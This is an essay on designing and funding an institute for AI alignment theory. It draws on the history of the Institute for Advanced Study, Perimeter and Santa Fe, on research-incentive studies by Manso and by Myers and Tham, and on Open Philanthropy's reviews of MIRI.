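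The opposing view, that star researchers have a mixed record as leaders, gets some support from Princeton. Flexner, an education expert who did no mathematics, built a great mathematics school there by finding Veblen and giving him freedom. However, alignment theorists lack the broad agreement that mathematicians had in 1932 about who was good, so an outsider who asked five of them for advice might get five different lists of names.

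A director from inside the field might instead be partial to one school. Someone who has spent ten years on agent foundations may sincerely believe that singular learning theory misses the point, and a singular learning theorist is just as likely to think the same of agent foundations. Researchers from the other school would expect to lose every close decision, and the best of them might not apply. Bellah's supporters made a similar complaint about the historians and scientists who voted against him. The most acceptable director may be someone with a record in a neighbouring subject, such as theoretical computer science, who favours none of the schools and is willing to let others make most of the appointments.

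### Dividing up the choice

An institute could give several people the power to appoint and require no agreement between them. Suppose that one expert in four would support an unusual candidate, and that the experts judge independently. A single director would appoint her with a probability of 25%. A committee of five that decides by majority would do so only about 10% of the time. If any one of five people could appoint her alone, the probability would be

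1 − (0.75)⁵ ≈ 76%.

The same arithmetic applies to a bad candidate whom one expert in four would mistakenly support. So the method suits an institute that will accept many failures to get a few successes. It works best with fixed-term posts, where a bad appointment ends after five years. It fails if the five people all trained together, because their judgements wouldn't be independent.

In the mixed institute described earlier, with 8 permanent posts and 22 five-year posts, five choosers from different schools could each fill four of the five-year posts, at a cost of $2 million a year per chooser. The director would fill the remaining two and have a small fund for visitors, much as Oppenheimer did. Permanent appointments would need wider agreement, because everyone has to live with them for decades.

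Limiting the director's term would help less than it seems to. Even a director who served only five years could fill all 22 of the five-year posts. If all 30 posts were permanent, the same director would fill only about five. Short posts give more power to whoever makes the appointments, which is another reason to divide that job among several people. They should also have fixed terms that end in different years, so that the trustees can't replace them all at once after a change of opinion.

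Outside reviewers could then advise without having a veto. At ARPA-E they gave scores and comments, applicants could reply, and the programme director read both before making a recommendation. A different programme director took over when the usual one had a conflict of interest. That rule would be both more awkward and more necessary in alignment theory, where many candidates will be a chooser's former students or co-authors. Choosers who overrule the reviewers should write down why. Flexner's decisions went unrecorded, which left later trustees and professors with little information about them, and a rejected theorist deserves to know whether the objection was to her work or to her school.

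Finally, the professors need a formal way to challenge a director. In 1939 they had to win over trustees in private, and in 1973 they took their case to the newspapers. An institute's rules could guarantee an outside review of the director whenever, say, 60% of the permanent staff ask for one, and leave the decision to the trustees. Kaysen's opponents, 17 of 27 professors, would have just met that threshold.

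## Working without milestones or a set goal

A theorist without milestones can still have a set goal, meaning a question she is paid to answer. Suppose an institute hires her to find out what it means for an AI system to have a goal, and promises her eight years' salary whatever happens. She has no milestones, but if she spends the eight years on knot theory, the institute has reason to complain. A young university professor often has milestones but no set goal. He can study anything, but he must publish enough by a certain year to keep his job. A permanent professor at the Institute for Advanced Study has neither constraint, and a grantee of the Alignment Project has both.

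People who want an institute for alignment theory mainly want researchers to work without milestones, while the best-known defence of the older institutes is mostly a case for working without a set goal.

### Flexner's defence of curiosity

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) argued in Harper's magazine that society should leave scholars alone. He wrote the essay in his last year as the Institute's director. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard (2017) counts it among the classic texts on research.

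Flexner started with a conversation in which George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, told him that the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi was the most useful scientist in the world. Flexner replied that Marconi had supplied only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had done the mathematics in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888. Flexner thought somebody was bound to invent the radio after that.

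Flexner believed that neither Maxwell nor Hertz cared whether their work had a use, and that the same was true of Michael Faraday, whose experiments led to the electrical industry. He also cited the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who for decades didn't dare to publish his work on non-Euclidean geometry. The theory of relativity would have been impossible without that geometry.

Flexner concluded that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. A use may take a long time to appear, and often someone other than the original researcher finds it. Einstein's 1924 and 1925 papers on an "ideal" gas seemed to have no application until about fifteen years later, when a physicist used them to explain why liquid helium flows so easily near absolute zero.

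Flexner also thought that looking for uses does harm, because it would have narrowed Faraday's curiosity. If administrators can't predict the useful discoveries and may prevent them by trying, they should not interfere. He admitted that this would free some "harmless cranks" and waste some money. He judged the waste trivial compared with the benefits, which he said were enormous in the case of bacteriology.

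Flexner also argued in the essay that a mathematical truth, like a symphony, is worth having for its own sake. He hoped the Institute's work would turn out to be useful, but he expressly declined to defend the Institute on that ground.

The main weakness of Flexner's argument from usefulness is that he picked discoveries that had become famous for their uses and traced them back to curious people. He didn't count the curious people whose work led nowhere, or ask how often research with a practical aim succeeds. Suppose 1,000 curiosity-driven projects produce ten great discoveries, while 100 practical projects produce five. An essayist would find twice as many stories about curiosity, even though the practical projects succeeded at five times the rate.

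Some of Flexner's own examples also count against him. Louis Pasteur reached general conclusions by working on diseased grapevines and the problems of brewing beer. Paul Ehrlich set out to cure syphilis and kept at it until he found the drug salvarsan, although his earlier methods, which helped doctors examine blood and tell bacteria apart, came from playing with dyes as a student. Frederick Banting's discovery of insulin also began with a practical problem. Flexner argued that curious scientists had by then accumulated so much knowledge that the time had come to ask practical questions.

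### How far the argument applies to alignment

An alignment institute would have a set goal, as Ehrlich did when he worked on syphilis. Its donors would want to know how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. A beautiful theory that explained nothing about AI would disappoint them, although it might be a great success at a mathematics institute. They therefore can't justify the institute with Flexner's claim that knowledge is worth having for its own sake.

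His point about prediction still partly holds. Nobody can predict which line of theory will explain what a goal is, so a director who fixes the method in advance may exclude the right one. This is a good reason to let theorists choose their own methods, but a much weaker reason to let them choose any question they like.

Ehrlich's success with syphilis depended on existing knowledge, so it matters whether alignment theorists have enough to build on. They have some, since the FairBot proof uses a theorem from pure logic and singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry. If most of the necessary mathematics exists, donors should pay people to apply it. Otherwise, the missing piece could come from a mathematician who has never thought about AI, whom a donor wouldn't find by advertising for alignment theorists. But universities and the Institute for Advanced Study already employ thousands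 of mathematicians, so a new institute would probably add more by applying existing mathematics to alignment.

A set goal needs loose boundaries. A theorist who studies agency might need a new theorem in logic that will take three years to prove. A strict director could call this a distraction, but Gauss's geometry suggests that the director could be wrong. A workable rule would let her follow the problem wherever it goes, provided she can explain in a page how the theorem would help with the original question. The explanation may turn out to be wrong, but its purpose is to keep people from drifting into another subject without noticing.

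### How the older institutes check on their researchers

When a Harvard professor asked Flexner what his duties in Princeton would be, Flexner told him he would have none, "only opportunities". Flexner's essay describes an institute with no faculty meetings or committees, where professors and Members did as they pleased.

The Institute scrutinized scholars before they arrived. Its professors admitted Members only "if deemed worthy", and Flexner called it a paradise for scholars who had "won the right to do as they please". The checks on permanent appointments later became stricter, as the dispute over Robert Bellah showed. But once appointed, a professor can work for decades without anyone formally deciding whether he should stay. This system depends on predicting from someone's record how well they will work unsupervised, which is difficult in a field as young as alignment theory.

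The Perimeter Institute continues to evaluate researchers after they arrive. Every faculty member sends the executive director a yearly report on their research. Managers track publications and citations, and junior faculty have a review partway through their terms. An international committee of scientists reviews tenured appointments and promotions. The institute's *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement*, which its executive director submitted to an Ontario minister, lists eight objectives, the last of which is to "demonstrate excellent return on investment". Over eight months, Perimeter counted 457 papers, 195 talks and more than 5.6 million views of its YouTube videos.

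The Perimeter Institute also has yearly targets, including one for papers that reach 500 or more citations. It missed that target in 2024/25, when a change of accounting dates cut its year to eight months, and it expects to meet such targets in full-length years. Because a physics paper usually needs years to collect 500 citations, the target mostly measures work finished long ago and gives researchers little reason to hurry now.

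In return for Perimeter's current multi-year funding, the Government of Canada expects broad results such as new scientific knowledge, wider scientific literacy and, eventually, economic and social benefits. The published summary doesn't name any physics problem that Perimeter has to solve.

Perimeter thus answers to its funders mainly as a whole. Its 70 postdoctoral researchers and 78 doctoral students add to the faculty's output, so it could report hundreds of papers even if one of its professors published nothing. An institute for alignment theory could protect individuals in the same way. With only 30 theorists, though, each person would have more effect on the totals, and promising funders a set number of papers would push everyone towards small, safe results.

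The Simons Foundation's Investigator awards, research fellowships and collaborations all have fixed terms. The foundation can therefore stop supporting someone by letting an award end, which is gentler than cancelling a grant over a missed milestone. Fixed terms may still make researchers cautious if they expect to need a renewal.

### Why an early test discourages exploration

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso modelled how the timing of a test affects people's willingness to try something new. An employee works for two periods, and in each she can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at the first attempt, but if it succeeds, she learns that it is probably better than the known one and can use it again.

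A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. The known method yields 1 in each period, or 2 in total. The new method has a probability of 0.2 of being a good one, in which case it yields 4 every time. Otherwise it always yields 0. One attempt reveals which it is, and after a failure the researcher returns to the known method. The expected yields from exploring are:

first period: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

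second period: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6

total: 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4

Exploring yields less than the known method in the first period (0.8 against 1) but more over both periods (2.4 against 2). The advantage comes entirely from what the researcher learns and can use later.

Now suppose the employer tests everyone after the first period and dismisses anyone with nothing to show. Four out of five explorers will lose their jobs, while everyone who used the known method will keep theirs. If the salary is 1 per period, an explorer expects to earn 1.2 and a cautious colleague 2. A prudent researcher therefore won't explore, even though the employer would gain if she explored and then stayed.

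More time makes exploration worth trying at longer odds. In this example, with *n* periods, exploring pays if the probability that the new method is good is at least

1 / (3*n* + 1).

That is 1 in 7 for two periods and 1 in 31 for ten. Manso makes the same general point about longer horizons, and adds that a team should explore more than a lone worker because every member can use a discovery. Both points favour an institute where theorists stay for years and talk to each other.

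Manso proposes that employers tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for later success. Under the best contract for exploration, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, because the known method is more likely to succeed at first and an early success may only show that the person used it. *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso's own summary, gives tenure as one example of an arrangement that protects people when they fail.

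The employer also has to commit in advance to keeping a researcher whose work fails. Otherwise it may be tempted to replace her, and if she expects that, she won't take the risk. A written contract from the institute would therefore protect her better than a director's assurance that everyone understands theory is slow.

The model doesn't support removing all checks, though. Manso found that timely feedback is essential for exploration, since people need to know when to abandon a new method. He also found that the threat of dismissal pushes people towards known methods, but also stops them from doing nothing. Either effect can be larger, so an employer who wants exploration should sometimes be quicker to dismiss people. A milestone combines feedback with a threat, and giving the feedback alone would often be better.

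Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory, where subjects had to find the best location for a lemonade stand. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of subjects whose contract didn't penalise early failure and rewarded later success ended at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those whose pay depended on performance throughout. Of the three, the fixed wage most resembles a permanent salary with no reviews. The game was much easier to score than research, because the experimenters knew the best location, whereas a theorist who proposes a definition of "goal" may wait years to learn whether she has succeeded.

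### Howard Hughes investigators and government grantees

Biomedical research offers a test of Manso's contract with real careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds scientists on similar terms. It tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets them experiment freely. Scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, face short review cycles, must define their deliverables in advance and risk losing their funding after a failure.

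Howard Hughes appoints outstanding people, so a simple comparison would mostly show that it chooses well. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, therefore compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists of similar accomplishment. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from his or her background, and used these estimates to weight the comparison so that the two groups resembled each other. They then compared how each group's work changed over time, which removes any constant difference between them, such as one always having been somewhat more productive.

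The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new topics. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) notes that the investigators also produced more low-impact papers. One would expect both more successes and more failures from people who take larger risks. Economists after tenure, by contrast, had more weak papers and fewer strong ones.

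This study is the best evidence so far that patient funding helps researchers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of milestones. Howard Hughes awards are also larger and longer than NIH grants, and any of these differences could have produced the result. The people who choose investigators may also notice promise that doesn't show up in a publication record, such as an experiment that is about to work. Statistical weighting can't correct for something the researchers didn't measure. Manso helped test a prediction of his own theory, so a replication by others would also be valuable.

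The Howard Hughes investigators were elite biologists who already had laboratories and secure or promising careers. An alignment theorist needs less equipment and may have no career to return to. Howard Hughes does eventually review its investigators, so the results support late, forgiving reviews but are no evidence for having no reviews at all. Howard Hughes has since extended its awards from five years to seven, which it says lets scientists take more risk.

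### Evidence from Japan and from American professors

A university can also free its researchers from competition by giving them a regular budget without judging each project, which is known as block funding. Japan's national universities relied heavily on block funding until 2004, when they became independent bodies and the government began to shift towards competitive grants. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) compared the novelty of papers supported by competitive grants with that of papers supported by block funding.

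In a conference summary of their study, Walsh, Lee and Wang report that competitive selection is less receptive to novel ideas from researchers with low academic status. This suggests that these researchers would gain most from a salary without project competitions, though it doesn't show that block funding is better for everyone. A young alignment theorist with an odd definition of agency, for example, has little status to help her win a grant. However, the study compared ways of choosing projects, and a project chosen without competition can still have milestones.

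Myers and Tham looked at the length of grants in a survey of 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. Each professor imagined receiving an unexpected grant. The survey varied the amount at random, from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length, from two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five:

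- pursue riskier projects
- work faster
- move to topics less related to their current work
- enlarge their current projects
- make their results more accurate or reliable

Professors with longer grants were less likely to choose to work faster. On average, a longer grant made no clear difference to whether they chose riskier projects, but doubling the length raised the probability of choosing them by about seven percentage points more for professors with tenure than for those without. For realistic changes, such as making a grant 15% to 30% longer, Myers and Tham expect the share of professors who choose a given strategy to move by only one or two percentage points.

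They conclude that long grants and job security work best together. An eight-year grant does little to encourage a professor to take risks if she comes up for tenure in three years. Similarly, removing milestones at a richly endowed institute would do little for a theorist who had to renew her contract every year, unless the institute also lengthened the contract.

In a second exercise, the professors compared a short grant with a longer one and stated how much money would make the two equally attractive. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, on grants worth nearly $800,000. This suggests they placed little value on extra time, but they already had jobs, and many needed the money for staff and equipment. Myers and Tham expected professors with more expensive research to care more about money, and their results fit that. A theorist who needs little beyond a salary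 would probably give up more money for an extra year.

Few grants would suit her. Of about 222,000 grants to these universities between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. Even without an endowment, an institute for theorists could fill part of that gap by making modest but unusually long commitments.

The survey is limited because it asked professors what they would do with hypothetical money, and only about 3% of those invited completed it, although they resembled the others in grants and publications. Myers and Tham suspect that a grant's terms affect who applies more than how people work. If so, removing milestones would mainly change which theorists an institute attracts. Some would be bolder than the usual applicants, and others might just want to escape supervision.

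### What could replace milestones

An institute without milestones still needs a way to notice when a theorist has stopped working or a whole group is pursuing a failed idea. The evidence suggests criticising work often, without penalty, and making decisions rarely, with plenty of notice.

The frequent criticism could come from a yearly seminar where each theorist presents unfinished work to a few outsiders. They would send their comments to her, not to whoever decides on her contract, so she could say that a definition had problems without risking her salary. At Perimeter, by contrast, faculty send their yearly reports to the executive director, which probably makes the reports less candid.

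Outside reviews that affect a theorist's position could take place every five years. In an institute of 30 theorists, that means about six reviews a year, few enough for the reviewers to read the work and talk to its author. They would ask whether she had pursued the question seriously, whether her work still had a bearing on alignment and what she would do next, but not whether she had produced a promised result, since she wouldn't have promised one. Theorists on five-year terms would need the review early enough to leave time to find another job. Permanent posts could serve as the late reward in Manso's contract and go to people whose risky ideas had proved valuable by the end of a term or two.

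Theorists could also write an account of each serious idea they abandon. Suppose one of them spends two years on a definition of "goal", then finds that it fails for a delivery drone whose faulty map leads it to block traffic, because the definition implies that the drone wanted to block traffic. Her account would state the definition, describe the counterexample and say whether a weaker version might work. If no journal accepted it, the institute could publish it.

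Such accounts would help employers tell a failed attempt from idleness, a difficulty that makes them want milestones. Someone who has done no work would find it hard to explain in detail why a plausible idea fails. The accounts could also save other people's time. At $500,000 a year per theorist, a month of writing costs about $42,000, and two years spent repeating the same mistake cost $1 million. The month is worth it if the account has more than about a 4% chance of preventing one such repetition.

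The system would fail if the institute began to count the accounts. A director who expected two a year would give theorists a reason to drop ideas too soon, or to start on weak ones they could easily refute. A theorist who had spent six years on one promising idea would have nothing to submit, though she may be the kind of person the institute was set up to support.

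## Judging work in a field without agreed standards

An institute that lets a theorist spend six years on one idea has to choose her well, because it will have few chances to correct a mistake. Mathematics institutes can do this because referees can check a candidate's proofs line by line, and the leading people in her subject mostly agree on how good she is. Alignment theorists also prove theorems, and software can now check some of the proofs. The objection to an alignment institute is that a correct proof is much weaker evidence of good work in this field than in mathematics.

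Nobody disputes the FairBot proof, for example, but a sceptic can doubt that it reveals much about neural networks. Two experts can therefore agree on every line of a candidate's work and disagree completely about whether to hire her. Mathematicians also argue about which theorems matter, but they agree that some old open problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are important. The rival schools of alignment theory have no list of problems that they all consider important.

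Quantum foundations and complexity science both had trouble judging work without agreed standards. The Perimeter Institute supported research in quantum foundations, and the Santa Fe Institute was founded to study complexity science.

### Quantum foundations at the Perimeter Institute

Quantum theory predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it says the world is like. Quantum foundations, the study of that question, was for decades a poor career choice. When the young physicist Alain Aspect went to John Bell in the 1970s with a plan to test Bell's theorem about entangled particles, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job. Aspect shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for such experiments.

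Perimeter hired Lucien Hardy from Oxford in 2002, soon after it opened. According to Perimeter Institute, he already had a reputation in quantum foundations from his early work on entangled particles. In 2001 he had also derived the mathematics of quantum theory from five simple axioms. So Perimeter took little risk on his ability when it gave him a place where his subject counted as physics. Robert Spekkens and Elie Wolfe joined later. Perimeter Institute's *Quantum foundations* describes a group of two faculty, six postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students, which is a small commitment for an institute of Perimeter's size.

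Some of the group's best-known results are "foil theories", which describe imaginary worlds that differ from ours in a known way. Perimeter Institute's *Defining the axioms of quantum theory and foil theory tests* credits the institute's researchers with two of the most prominent. In Spekkens's toy theory, the world is classical, but there is a limit on what anyone can know about it. The simplest system has four possible states, and an observer can at best narrow these down to two. The six possible pairs are states of knowledge that behave much like six standard states of the simplest quantum system. Much of what looks strange about quantum theory might therefore come from limited knowledge.

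Jonathan Barrett's Boxworld departs from quantum theory in the other direction. In one game, two players who can't communicate each receive a random 0 or 1 and answer with a 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case the answers must differ. The best ordinary strategy wins 75% of the time. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time, and players in Boxworld always win, though they still can't send each other a message. The ban on instant messages therefore can't explain why players in our world win at most about 85% of the time.

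Outsiders' judgements of the group are harder to find than its own. Perimeter reports that four of its former postdocs in the subject obtained academic posts over five years. Other institutions made those appointments, so they are some evidence of the group's quality, but Perimeter doesn't say how many people left without one. The group has also worked with experimenters at the nearby Institute for Quantum Computing to set limits on how far nature can depart from quantum theory, though physicists still disagree about what the theory means.

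Perimeter's researchers had shared tests for their work that alignment theorists lack. Proposed axioms for quantum theory have to recover mathematics that physicists already accept, and physicists can compare a foil theory's predictions with measurements. Alignment theorists have no accepted theory that a definition of "goal" must recover. Perimeter's experience is therefore good evidence that an institute can rescue an unfashionable subject that has a shared test, but weaker evidence about a subject without one.

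### The dispute over complexity science

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute started with a bolder aim. In a lecture in the early 1990s, the computer scientist John Holland argued that economies, immune systems, embryos and computer networks follow the same general principles. He thought those principles might help with problems as different as AIDS and trade balances.

The science journalist John Horgan found little sign of such a theory when he wrote about the institute for *Scientific American* in *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995). He described six full-time researchers, 50 external faculty, a $5 million budget and a great deal of good publicity. The researchers couldn't agree on what complexity was, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had collected at least 31 definitions. One of them measures a text's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it,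 which makes random typing by monkeys more complex than *Finnegans Wake*.

The most famous idea was that complex things arise at "the edge of chaos". Christopher Langton and Norman Packard experimented with cellular automata, programs in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours. They concluded that such a system computes best somewhere between rigid order and chaos. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, who also worked at Santa Fe, ran their own experiments, and the results didn't support this. Mitchell complained that the idea's defenders kept changing its definition.

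Per Bak's theory of self-organized criticality fared somewhat better. Bak argued that a growing sandpile settles into a state where small avalanches are common and large ones rare, in a regular mathematical proportion. He saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock markets and extinctions. Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago found that their sandpile swung between stillness and large avalanches, though Bak replied that other experiments had confirmed his model. Even a perfect fit might not have meant much, because many unrelated things also fit a bell curve. Crutchfield told Horgan that "if a theory applies to everything, it may really apply to nothing". Alignment theorists who want one definition of agency to cover thermostats, bacteria and language models face the same danger.

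Horgan was hardly neutral, since a year later he published *The End of Science*, which argued that science was running into its limits. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Murray Gell-Mann and “The End of Science”* that Gell-Mann, a founder of the Santa Fe Institute, said the thesis deserved an Ig Nobel award. But much of the case against the unified theory came from people connected with the institute. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found it, complained of "tremendous hype". The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike systems on computers, "basically a fact-free science".

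Defenders mostly responded by proposing a more modest goal. Mitchell had already told Horgan that a unified theory wouldn't be very useful, and her 2009 book *Complexity: A Guided Tour* recommends looking for "common principles" rather than laws that hold for all complex systems. *Complexity*, a review of the book in Physics Today, endorses that advice. The reviewer for the Evolution & Medicine Review thought the claims associated with Santa Fe had often been exaggerated but found many of the ideas stimulating and worth knowing. The Santa Fe Institute now describes its goal as finding "shared patterns and regularities" across systems.

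The smaller goal is more believable, but it is also very hard to fail at. A blogger at Science 2.0 worried that if there are no common principles, this might never become obvious, and people would keep searching for decades. Horgan hasn't changed his mind. In *The Chaoplexity Delusion* (2024), he calls chaos and complexity theory a set of tools that work well in some contexts and not in others.

Even on that view, the institute may have been worth what it cost. Crutchfield helped develop computational mechanics, which Simplex now applies to neural networks. A donor in 1990 who wanted a unified theory of complex systems would have been disappointed, but one who wanted new tools might have been satisfied. Nobody has worked out whether those tools justified the cost, or whether universities would have produced them anyway.

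The institute's finances may have made the exaggeration worse. According to Horgan, researchers sometimes discussed dropping the word "complexity" as meaningless, but always decided that it was too valuable for public relations. An institute that depends on gifts and grants has a reason to keep a popular word. With an endowment, alignment theorists would have less need to promise a grand theory every year, though they might still promise one to get the endowment.

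### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy seriously tried to judge alignment theory from outside. It was considering a large grant to MIRI, which then worked mainly on agent foundations, but it couldn't find many people who were clearly qualified to assess that work.

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months it considered particularly noteworthy. The funder had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. For example, someone might reasonably give a 10% chance that an uncomputed digit of π is a 7. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

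Open Philanthropy assigned four of the pieces to two of its technical advisers each, and commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make advanced AI safer. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on self-reasoning was an exception; its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. A draft by Vanessa Kosoy, who now leads CORAL, got very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially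 unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years.

The four advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, knew the subject well. But all four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that proposed studying safety through the machine learning of the day, so they were judging a rival approach. Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The funder suggested that he might understand the case for MIRI's work better than the others. He may equally have got used to an odd way of framing the problem, and there was no independent way to tell.

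The funder gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, partly because it was unsure of its own verdict and partly because so few other people worked on the problem. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment and the time its staff had spent on the review. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The $500,000 was still MIRI's largest grant up to then (MIRI 2016).

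### The paper the outside reviewers didn't see

The outside reviewers had seen only four of the five pieces. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. No trader who uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit any pattern of errors in the prices that an efficient program could detect, so this condition rules out such errors in the long run.

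In 2017 a highly regarded machine-learning researcher reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The funder had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research on balance, but had become more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

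It may seem rash to give so much weight to one enthusiast after so many lukewarm reviews, but there is a good argument for it. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that reviewers without time for a long exchange would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, their verdicts contained little information. Suppose a funder puts the chance that a group's work is excellent at 20%. Reviewers are unimpressed by excellent work 80% of the time, because it is so unfamiliar, and by ordinary work 95% of the time. After an unimpressed review, the chance that the work is excellent is

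(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

After an enthusiastic review it is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 50%.

The numbers are invented, but whenever most reviewers dislike everything, a rare favourable review should count for more than an unfavourable one. But a funder who asks enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If it consults ten reviewers and learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, the chance falls from 50% to about 36%. Open Philanthropy had already looked for an enthusiast and failed to find one, so the favourable review should have been discounted somewhat.

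The 2017 grant was for general support. MIRI was then turning to engineering and planned to spend most of the money on salaries, including those of research engineers, so a favourable review of a piece of theory helped to pay for engineering. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further $2.65 million over two years, which brought the three grants to $6.9 million. A committee investigated that grant, and the funder's view of the arguments for and against it had changed little. Large funders later turned away from agent foundations, as Ryan Kidd noted in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, and MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

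These later events don't show who was right in 2016. Every leading AI system is now based on deep learning, so the condition in the advisers' warning now looks likely to hold. But the advisers predicted that agent foundations wouldn't help with such systems, and nobody has yet built a system that could fairly test this. MIRI's leaders left theory largely because they thought time was short, which is a separate objection from the reviewers' doubts about quality.

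### New places to publish

A hiring committee could rely more on publications if alignment theorists had journals that other people trusted. Organisers connected with Iliad began to build one at a conference of about 120 people in 2024. They took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that they assigned reviewers at random from among those who had submitted papers, so many judged work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard.

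Reviewers for the 2025 conference earned $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of these experiments, has released three of the summaries. In one, Daniel Herrmann reviews a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent using a decision theory would choose to keep using it. Herrmann warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He values the paper for making the vague idea of a fair test for decision theories precise. In another summary, the reviewer finds it unclear what a model of general intelligence implies in practice. Both reviewers' reservations concern assumptions and relevance, which checking the proofs would not have settled.

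The Alignment Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. These can be theorems, formal frameworks or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors reject most papers that only report a benchmark, a dataset or findings about a model's internals. The journal welcomes failed attempts to formalize an idea, provided the authors can explain the failure, so it might publish a theorist's account of a definition she had abandoned. The journal plans to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper in total. It began by inviting selected papers and intends to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

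The journal accepts a paper only if it is correct, improves understanding and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. That last condition lets the editors publish good work from rival schools without choosing between them. The senior editors include Kosoy and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, who work in quite different traditions. But a hiring committee with one vacancy has to choose between schools, and the journal's acceptance decisions won't settle that choice.

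Philosophical work may remain hard to publish. When MacKinlay and Riedel announced the journal in *An Alignment Journal*, a reader argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative papers by people still unclear about their own ideas. A member of the journal's team replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal, but that excluding the work that matters would be pointless. The published scope now includes moral philosophy, but a first, confused attempt to say what a goal is would probably still fail the test of being precise enough to be wrong.

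Established conferences are also making room for alignment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a special track on it at its January 2026 meeting in Singapore. Reviewers had to ask whether each paper addressed a central problem, engaged with earlier alignment research, offered something new and evaluated its approach well enough to prove it useful for achieving or understanding alignment. The track's listed topics include oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance (AAAI, 2025). A theorist could submit a paper under several of these, but an experiment would meet the evaluation criterion more easily than a definition would.

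### Choosing people when the judges disagree

An institute could avoid much of the dispute by choosing people for their work in a neighbouring discipline, where researchers agree more on whose work is good. Good researchers do take up AI safety work. Murfet left a permanent post in mathematics at Melbourne for Timaeus, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for arithmetic geometry, now also works on OpenAI's safety team. This method would find people who can do difficult work, but not necessarily people who can judge which problems matter for AI. In 2016 an outside expert admired MIRI's paper on self-reasoning, but the advisers still doubted the research programme it belonged to. The method would also miss a young theorist whose only good work is in alignment, so it suits senior posts better than junior ones.

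Hiring from several schools of thought protects an institute against choosing the wrong one, and Santa Fe's history suggests that it can also provide informed critics. Crutchfield and Mitchell were well placed to test the edge-of-chaos idea because they understood it and didn't depend on its being true. An institute would get this benefit only if members of one school examined another's claims. It could pay them to do so, as the Alignment Journal pays reviewers. At $3,000 a paper, careful reviews of a candidate's five best papers would cost $15,000, about a thousandth of the cost of a permanent post. Reviewers could also spend a few weeks with the candidate, which would give them the time for discussion that MIRI said its own reviewers lacked.

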